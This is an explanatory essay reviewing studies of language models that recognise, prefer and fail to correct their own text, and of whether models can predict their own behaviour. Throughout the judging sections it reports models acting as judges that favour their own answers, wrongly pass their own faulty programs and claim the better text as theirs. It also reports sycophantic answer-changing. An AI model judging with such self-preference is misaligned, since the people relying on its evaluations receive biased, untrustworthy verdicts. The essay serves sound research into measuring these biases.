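In a 2024 fine-tuning study, Panickssery and colleagues tested whether a judge that gets better at recognising its own text also favours it more. They measured recognition as the average probability a model gives to its own news summary when asked which of two summaries it wrote, and preference as the average probability it gives to its own when asked which it prefers. A score of 0.5 is chance on both measures. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4's recognition score was 0.67 on XSum articles and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which is close to chance.

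They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, that is, they continued training them on a small set of examples. Each example paired the model's own summary with one by another model or a person, and the model learned to output the number of its own summary. They trained the models on 500 articles from one collection and tested them on the remaining 500 and on articles from the other collection.

Training can change a model in ways that have nothing to do with recognition. As a control, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

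| Training | Recognition, XSum | Preference, XSum | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSum | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability, on CNN | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

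Recognition training raised GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries almost exactly as much as it raised recognition, even on the collection it hadn't been trained on. Across all the trained models, the two scores lay roughly on a straight line. Panickssery and colleagues also found that training hadn't improved the models' writing, so better quality didn't justify the stronger preference. Judges gave the new summaries an average score of 0.46 against the old ones.

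The results for Llama 2 are less consistent. After training on XSum, its recognition score fell from 0.514 to 0.454 on XSum but rose from 0.505 to 0.793 on CNN/DailyMail. These scores are average probabilities, not accuracies, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both models reached over 90% accuracy.

The control models fell on the same straight line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that side effects of fine-tuning don't explain the link. But the length row suggests that they could. Training a model to pick the longer summary teaches it nothing about authorship, yet both scores on CNN/DailyMail fell below 0.2. Presumably GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter, and the model kept picking the longer text whatever the question was.

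The recognition and preference prompts are nearly identical, and both ask for a "1" or a "2". If training teaches a model to pick a certain kind of text, and the model does so for both questions, its two scores will be about equal. When the two scores are plotted against each other, all the trained models will then lie on a straight line, whether or not recognition causes preference.

Llama 2's results before training support the same conclusion. It recognised its own summaries no better than chance, but on XSum its confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its confidence that the summary was better (Kendall's τ = 0.73). Ignoring ties, this means that the two measures put more than 86% of all pairs of examples in the same order. A model that can't recognise its own text can't prefer it because of recognition, so its answers to both questions must depend on something else, such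 as which summary it thinks is better.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. They claim only that models that recognise their own text well show more self-preference overall. They leave open whether a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises that text, and suggest rewording texts to find out, as Mahbub and Feng later did.

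### Models claim text that they think is good

More recent work has made recognition scores harder to interpret. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on answers to 250 prompts of four kinds: summaries of how-to articles, open-ended chats, safety-related questions and programming problems. They showed the models either two texts side by side or one text at a time. The texts appeared either inside an ordinary message or in the conversation as if they were the model's own earlier replies. In other runs, they kept the wording of the questions nearly the same but asked about quality instead of authorship.

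Models were better at recognising their own text when the other model was weaker. St. Amand and colleagues measured the models' strength with ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. When the models saw two texts in an ordinary message, their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points they led the other model by. On the fitted line, a typical model was right about 60% of the time against an equal, 75% against a model rated 100 points lower, and 45% against one rated 100 points higher.

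The 45% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because models tend to claim the text they think is better. That habit would give the right answer against a weaker competitor and the wrong one against a stronger competitor. Across the four ways of presenting the texts, the difference in rating explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.23 to 0.34) for a given model and kind of task.

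St. Amand and colleagues also compared how often each model identified its own text with how often it rated that text higher. When models saw two texts side by side, R² was between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of task. It was lower when they saw one text at a time, from 0.04 to 0.75, but most scores in that setting were close to chance, which weakens any correlation.

The high values for pairs don't show whether a model claims a text because it prefers it, or prefers the text because it recognizes it as its own. The dependence on ratings is more informative because the ratings come from human votes. If a model were identifying its own style, a stronger competitor might make the task harder, but it shouldn't push the model's accuracy below chance.

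This matters most when a judge votes for its own wrong answer. Suppose we ask the model that miscounted the endpoints which of two solutions it wrote, the one that ends in 21 or the one that ends in 19. It judges 21 to be correct, so it will probably pick that solution, and the experimenter will record a successful recognition even if style had no effect on the choice. Shared misconceptions can therefore raise both recognition scores and self-votes. St. Amand and colleagues note that they did not control for the correctness or length of the texts.

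### Models of similar strength

Claiming the better text is less useful when both models are equally good. St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy against an equal by reading it off the fitted line where the difference in rating is zero. Here are five of the models, with texts in an ordinary message:

| Model | Two texts side by side | One text at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
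| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all models | 59.9% | 54.0% |

With two texts, 21 of 23 models scored above 50%, and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval was above 50%. (The same model with and without reasoning counts as two.) The intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if comparisons with the same competitor were independent.

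The other approach was to keep only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, where people would choose the stronger model about 53% of the time. This restriction reduced the correlations between a model's rating and how well it recognised its own text in pairs from 0.58–0.80 to 0.03–0.27. Much of the apparent skill of strong models had come from being compared with weaker ones. Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still among the best, but few comparisons were left, and more of them were between models from the same developer. Two models with equal ratings may also differ in quality on a particular kind of task.

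So some models can probably recognize their own text without relying on quality, at least when they see two texts together. Recognition could therefore explain self-preference in pairwise judging. It's a less convincing explanation when a judge sees a single answer, because most models were then close to chance at recognizing their own text.

### Recognition training and later judging

St. Amand and colleagues also applied the 2024 study's idea to newer models. They trained GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.0 30B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise their own text, then had them judge answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. Each judge ranked its original model's answers among those of the other models. Ranking resembles the training question less than the 2024 study's preference prompt did, so a model is less likely to carry over a habit of picking "1" or "2".

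In another version, they trained a model to claim somebody else's text. They reasoned that if recognition training merely made a judge more sensitive to style, it wouldn't raise the rank of the model whose text the judge had learned to claim. These are the results after training on pairs of chat answers:

| Judge | Learned to claim answers by | Change in those answers' average rank |
|---|---|---|
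| GPT-OSS 20B | Itself | 0.76 places higher |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | Itself | 0.45 places higher |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B | 1.14 places higher |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.33 places higher |

The effect was smaller when the training showed one text at a time (0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen) and weaker and less consistent after training on the other kinds of task. Llama 3.1 8B instead ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions.

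Training two of the three models to claim a text as their own led them to rank it higher, even when the claim was false. This supports the recognition route better than the 2024 study did, but a simpler explanation is still possible. The training rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing text that reads like Qwen's, so it may have kept favouring such text without treating it as its own.

One way to check would be to train two copies of GPT-OSS on the same pairs. Both would learn to pick Qwen's text, but one would be asked "Which of these did you write?" and the other "Which of these did Qwen write?" If only the first copy then ranked Qwen's answers higher, the claim of authorship would matter. If both did, learning to pick Qwen's text would be enough to cause the preference.

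Training can also create a link between recognition and voting, since an untrained judge might recognise its own text but ignore that when it votes. St. Amand and colleagues didn't measure whether the new rankings were more or less accurate either, so we don't know whether the trained judges became more likely to favour worse answers.

### Familiarity without recognition

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) argue in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that familiarity is the real cause. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.4% of cases where they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues treat this 52-point difference as GPT-4's self-preference. It was the largest of the eight models', but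 some of it may arise because when a strong model loses, the two answers tend to be close in quality and therefore harder to judge.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues computed the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair and grouped pairs with similar differences. Most of the judges favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six judges in this analysis, the votes were about the same in both sets when the difference in perplexity was the same. For all six, their own answers were more predictable to them on average than other models' answers. So a judge could favour its own answers just by favouring predictable text.

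This has three problems as a general explanation. The analysis excludes GPT-4, because OpenAI doesn't reveal the probabilities needed to compute perplexity, and it also excludes GPT-3.5. The six remaining judges are small models from 2023, and three of them slightly underrated their own answers. One of those three, oasst-pythia-12b, was also among the four judges that most strongly preferred predictable text, so something else must have lowered its ratings of its own answers.

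These judges may also have been too weak to recognise their own text. Llama 2, a model of similar size from the same year, did no better than chance at recognising its own. A judge that can't recognise its own text can favour it only because it is familiar, and we can't conclude that stronger judges favour theirs for the same reason.

Low perplexity can reflect what a judge knows as well as how it writes. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that texts with high perplexity may be about subjects the judge doesn't fully understand. A correct solution to a hard problem may have high perplexity because the judge couldn't have found it. Rejecting it for that reason would fit the difficulty explanation. The conversations have human votes but mostly no answer key, so the analysis can't separate a preference for familiar wording from a preference for familiar mistakes.

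### Comparing equally familiar answers

In their rubric study, Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity and recognition on newer models and, for two of the three benchmarks, with programs supplying the ground truth. For each of nine judges with public weights, they sorted all the answers into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each quarter. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 there, because the judge would be comparing answers of similar familiarity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and calculated separate ratios for the judge's own answers that it claimed and those that it didn't. The ranges are 95% intervals:

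| Benchmark | Most familiar quarter | Own answers that the judge claimed | Own answers that it did not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |

On LiveCodeBench, in the quarter of answers most familiar to them, judges still wrongly passed their own failures about one and a half times as often as those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues conclude that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. We can't learn much from the other three quarters because few of a judge's own answers fall into them. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for instance, the ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

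Matching programs by quarter is coarse, however. Twelve models wrote the programs, so a judge's own make up about a twelfth of the total. If nearly all of them fall in the most familiar quarter, they make up about a third of that quarter, probably the most familiar third. The judge may therefore still find its own programs easier to predict than the ones they are compared with. A stricter test would pair each of its programs with another model's program of almost the same perplexity.

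Familiarity might also explain part, but not all, of the effect. The nine judges' ordinary ratios on LiveCodeBench average 1.79, compared with 1.48 in the most familiar quarter, although the two figures may weight the judges differently. *Who Judges Matters* also found that allowing for familiarity reduced, but did not remove, judges' preference for their own family.

The difference between 1.88 and 0.72 looks like good evidence for recognition. Pombal and colleagues read it that way, as support for the 2024 study. But the judges may have claimed the programs they thought were good, as the models in the study by St. Amand and colleagues did. Suppose a judge without any self-preference looks at 100 of its own faulty programs and believes that 60 of them work. It claims 80% of the programs that it thinks work and 30% of the rest:

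| | Programs it claims | Programs it does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misses the fault | 48 | 12 |
| Judge notices the fault | 12 | 28 |
| Share wrongly passed | 80% | 30% |

If this judge also misses the fault in 60% of other models' faulty programs, its overall ratio is 1. But its ratio is 1.33 for the programs it claims as its own and 0.50 for those it doesn't. The first ratio is 2.7 times the second, close to the real gap (1.88 / 0.72 = 2.6), even though authorship doesn't affect this judge's verdicts.

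Pombal and colleagues asked about one answer at a time, and St. Amand and colleagues found that in this format most models recognize their own answers barely better than chance. This makes it more likely that many of the claims reflected quality. The invented judge doesn't account for an overall ratio above 1, such as GPT-oss-120B's 5.97, which requires either self-preference or mistakes that are especially hard for the judge to notice. GPT-5, which had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, isn't among the nine judges, so neither analysis shows where its ratio comes from.

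Length made a large difference on LiveCodeBench but mattered less on the other two benchmarks. On HealthBench, the ratio rose only from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's answers to 1.10 for the longest, and IFEval showed no clear trend. Both explanations predict the increase on LiveCodeBench, because long programs may be harder to judge and also contain more clues to their author.

### Changing the judge's internal activations

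Researchers can also intervene inside the model. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers, called a steering vector, that distinguishes one kind of behaviour from another. For example, they can subtract the average activations on ordinary votes from the average on self-preferring votes. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, can make the behaviour more or less common without retraining.

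*Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper by Roytburg, Bozoukov and others, applied this to judges. They sorted examples of self-preference into justified and unjustified ones, and used two methods to build steering vectors. The vectors prevented self-preference in up to 97% of cases, but also made the judges unstable on legitimate evaluations, including those where the judge was right to vote for its own answer.

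If self-preference were a separate bonus that a judge added after assessing quality, a well-aimed vector should remove it without affecting the votes that the judge's own answers deserved. The instability suggests that the vectors also changed something the judge needs for ordinary judging, such as how strongly it favours the answer it agrees with. That would reduce votes for the judge's own answers, right or wrong, because a judge usually agrees with itself. The same change would also reduce those votes in a judge whose only problem was a shared misconception. But a steering vector can disturb a model in many ways at once, so the side effects don't prove that self-preference and ordinary judgement have the same source.

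A more informative experiment would apply the same vectors while the judge compares another model's wrong answer with the correct one. If the judge's support for its own wrong answers fell and its support for the other model's stayed the same, the vectors would be acting on something particular to the judge's own text. If both fell equally, the vectors would be changing how the judge treats wrong answers in general. As in the proxy test, the other model's answers would have to contain the same mistakes as the judge's own.

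## The same confusion in error correction and self-prediction

Both explanations can also fit failures in experiments without a judge. Suppose the model that miscounted the endpoints ends its solution with 21. It may fail to correct the mistake because it is in its own answer, or because it can't detect that 21 is wrong. When a model fails to predict its own behaviour, it may lack any special access to itself, or the prediction may be too hard for any model. A model that misjudges the sentence "This sentence has six words" may have trouble with the self-reference or just with counting words.

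### Correcting a planted error

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested error correction by planting mistakes in conversations with models. In one condition, the mistake was in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained the same question and mistake, and the model replied in a new turn. In the paper's example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted text is "The answer is 3." The model stops after this text when it appears in the model's own turn, but replies that the answer is 2 when it appears in the user's message.

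The question and the error are identical in both conditions, so a model that corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it. The model wrote neither version, so its own style can't explain the difference.

Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with genuine errors by language models. Fourteen models with open weights, none of them using long reasoning, reached the right answer this often on average:

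| Problems | Error in the model's own turn | Error in the user's message | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (success in own turn / success in user's message).

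For the word problems, the averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3 / 88.1 = 79%. The average across all models and sets is 64.5%. Difficulty can't explain a gap this large on questions like 1 + 1.

As with the ratios in the rubric study, a larger blind spot need not mean a larger difference. Llama-3.1-8B's 89% blind spot on the harder maths corresponds to a difference of only 16 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's 57% blind spot on the trivial questions corresponds to a difference of 57 points.

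### Authorship or position

Moving the error into the user's message changes the model's task as well as the apparent author. When the error is in its own turn, the model continues a text that already contains an answer, and most such texts end there. After a user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning. It may then reach the right answer without noticing the error, and this would still count as a correction. Tsui acknowledges that the role and the position in the conversation change together, and therefore makes claims about "conversational role" rather than authorship.

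The table's last column suggests that position matters a lot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the error was still in the model's own turn. But "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong, so we would need to know how often adding it makes a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several collections of examples used to train ordinary assistants, the median number of words like "Wait" or "However" per example is zero. In two large collections written by reasoning models, it is 30 and 170. Models trained on such examples have little or no blind spot. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 91.6% of the word problems when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. An ordinary model may therefore have the knowledge to correct an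 error but no habit of doing so halfway through an answer, whoever wrote the first half.

Tsui also built steering vectors from the two conditions and subtracted them while two small models processed an error in their own turn. Llama-3.1-8B's success on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 1.9%. That is more than a third of the way to the 65.2% the model reached when the error was in the user's message. But the two conditions differ in both role and position, so this result can't separate their effects.

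To separate them, an experiment should have the model start a new reply in both conditions. The wrong answer could be in one of the model's finished turns or in a message from the user, and the next message could ask "Is this right?" in both cases. Khullar and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with ratings of code instead of corrections.

### Errors that models really make

The selection effect found in judging also appears in error correction. Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and put them in a user's message, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reached the right answer on 89.5% of the word problems when the user's message contained a planted error, but on only 6.4% of 172 problems when the message contained an error the model had originally made. Excluding the two hardest sources of problems raised that figure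 only to 12.5%.

Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of its errors that a model knew enough to catch. But the comparison figure is 0% by construction, because the sample contains only errors that the models left uncorrected. A second attempt could fix some of them even if the error stayed in the model's own turn. Unless we measure how often that happens, we can't attribute the whole improvement to moving the error out of that turn. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could reduce the blind spot by passing one model's output to another as a message. For models like these three, the gain on natural errors would probably be modest.

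### Predicting one's own behaviour

For self-prediction, the control is a second model trained to predict the first. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict a property of their own response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the response's second character. It asked for a property because a model could produce the response itself just by answering the prompt.

They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a different model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had no special access to itself, the second should predict it about as well. On new sets of prompts, their accuracy was:

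| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

One model may be better at predicting in general, and one may be easier to predict. If these effects simply add up, both cancel out when we subtract the two cross-predictions from the two self-predictions:

(48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6) = 29.5.

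That is an average advantage of about 15 points for models predicting themselves. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage did not extend to harder predictions. When asked about a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the trained models did no better than always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its response internally and then identifying the property it was asked about, which it can't do for a whole review in one step. The failure doesn't show whether the model lacks access to itself, because the task may be too hard for any predictor.

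A result on sycophancy is more informative. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same about Llama. Both scores are well above the 50% baseline, so an advantage for Llama could have shown up. GPT-4o's greater general ability could still have hidden a small advantage.

### Access or similarity

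A model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models work differently. If so, a model very similar to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* with 21 open models, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

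For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The prompted preference comes from asking the model questions such as which sentence is better English. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

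A model's prompted preferences tended to match the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But they matched the model's own direct preferences no better than similarity alone would predict, and not significantly better than they matched those of a near-identical version. The correlation between a model's prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

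This test could miss some forms of self-access, however. Suppose model A's prompted preferences come only from its own direct preferences, plus noise that is unrelated to any model. For any other model B,

corr(prompted A, direct B) = corr(prompted A, direct A) × corr(direct A, direct B).

If A's correlation with itself is 0.20, its correlation with a near-twin of similarity 0.95 will be 0.19, and with a model of similarity 0.50 it will be 0.10. These values lie on a straight line, so similarity explains them all and the analysis shows no separate "same model" effect, even though A used only its own probabilities. One could instead predict each of A's prompted preferences from A's and the twin's direct preferences together, and check whether including A's own improves the prediction. The evidence from near-twins is also narrow, because only the OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters,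 had several near-twin versions.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since Song and colleagues didn't train models to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts both results. It attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no evidence in that advantage that models are aware of how they process information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar distinction. A model that simulates its own answer uses information that outsiders lack, but it needn't represent anything about its own internal states.

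Later results are mixed:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model predicted itself.
- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were correct, with or without training.
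- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that the ability varies across models and tasks.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped outside models predict it more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Those other models came from different families, so similarity could explain this advantage too.

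The ability may also be narrow where it exists. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training like that of Binder and colleagues improved how well models from four families predicted their own behavior on single prompts, but not how well they knew their general tendencies.

### Sentences about themselves

In *I am a Strange Dataset*, Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024) use "self" to refer to a sentence instead of a model. They wrote 200 sentence openings, each with a true and a false ending. One opening is "The penultimate word in this sentence is". Ending it with "is" makes the sentence true, while ending it with "sentence" makes it false, because the added word makes "is" the second-to-last word.

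A model could fail because it loses track of what "this sentence" refers to, or because it is bad at locating words. To separate these causes, Thrush and colleagues made controls for 95 of the examples by changing "this sentence" to "the following sentence" and adding the original sentence afterward. The model still had to count or locate words, but the statement it judged was about another sentence. The controls are longer, which could make them harder and hide some of the difficulty of self-reference.

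People scored between 89% and 93% on the original sentences. GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66%, depending on the method, and the other models mostly scored close to the 50% expected by chance. All of the models date from 2023, so these scores don't describe current models.

GPT-4 did better on the control by all five measures, but only one difference, of 12.1 points, was clearly larger than its margin of error (6.8 points). The other four ranged from 1.1 to 10.5 points. This is weak evidence that self-reference made the problems harder for GPT-4. Most of the other models did about equally well on the control, but they were near chance with and without self-reference. Thrush and colleagues say it is hard to be specific about why models fail until the models become more competent.

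The largest differences came from models that often failed to give a usable verdict. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 31 points higher on the control, and the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 26 points lower. Many replies from the open models contained neither "true" nor "false", so these differences probably reflect the format of the replies rather than self-reference.

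### Comparing at several levels of difficulty

The same procedure applies to these cases and to judging. The experimenter replaces "self" with an "other" that matches it as closely as possible, keeps the problem the same, and measures how much the result changes. In judging, the "other" can be a proxy answer with the same mistake, or the same text under another label.

The comparison can also expose a false sign of self-knowledge. In some experiments, researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers also asked such models whether a different, fictional model had an injected thought. The models had no evidence about the other model, but when the vector was added at certain layers, they said yes about as often as they did about themselves. This suggests a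 general tendency to say yes.

Repeating the comparison at several levels of difficulty matters because a test that is too hard or too easy can hide a real effect. Suppose self-reference halves the number of problems that a model can work out, and the model guesses between two options on the rest. If it can work out a share k of the problems, its score is k + (1 − k) / 2:

| Problems it can work out without self-reference | Score without self-reference | Score with self-reference | Difference |
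|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| 40% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Self-reference hurts performance by the same proportion in every row, but in the first row the difference is one point, or about one item in a set of 95. This is a floor effect, where scores are too close to chance to fall much further.

A ceiling effect hides differences when the errors are easy to correct. In Tsui's experiment, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, so moving those errors to the user's message could have raised its score by at most 2.4 points. Someone who tested only trivial questions would have concluded that the model had almost no blind spot. On the harder maths, it corrected 26.3% of the errors in its own turn and 58.0% in the user's message.

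Choosing suitable problems can reduce both effects. Song and colleagues kept only 294 of their 1,048 sentence pairs for the main grammar analysis, because a model can hardly match itself better than it matches other models on pairs where nearly all of them agree. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) likewise uses subsets of questions chosen to remove the patterns of right and wrong answers that models share.

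Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a test leaves room for an effect of "self" to appear, however. Song and colleagues' word-prediction experiment included nonsense sentences and random word sequences, on which models chose the original word over an alternative about half the time. Neither word was correct, so a model could score at this level and still have consistent preferences. Models' prompted preferences on these texts did match those of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, so they weren't pure noise. An experimenter who finds no effect of "self" needs a check like this to show that the same measurements can detect a difference known to exist.
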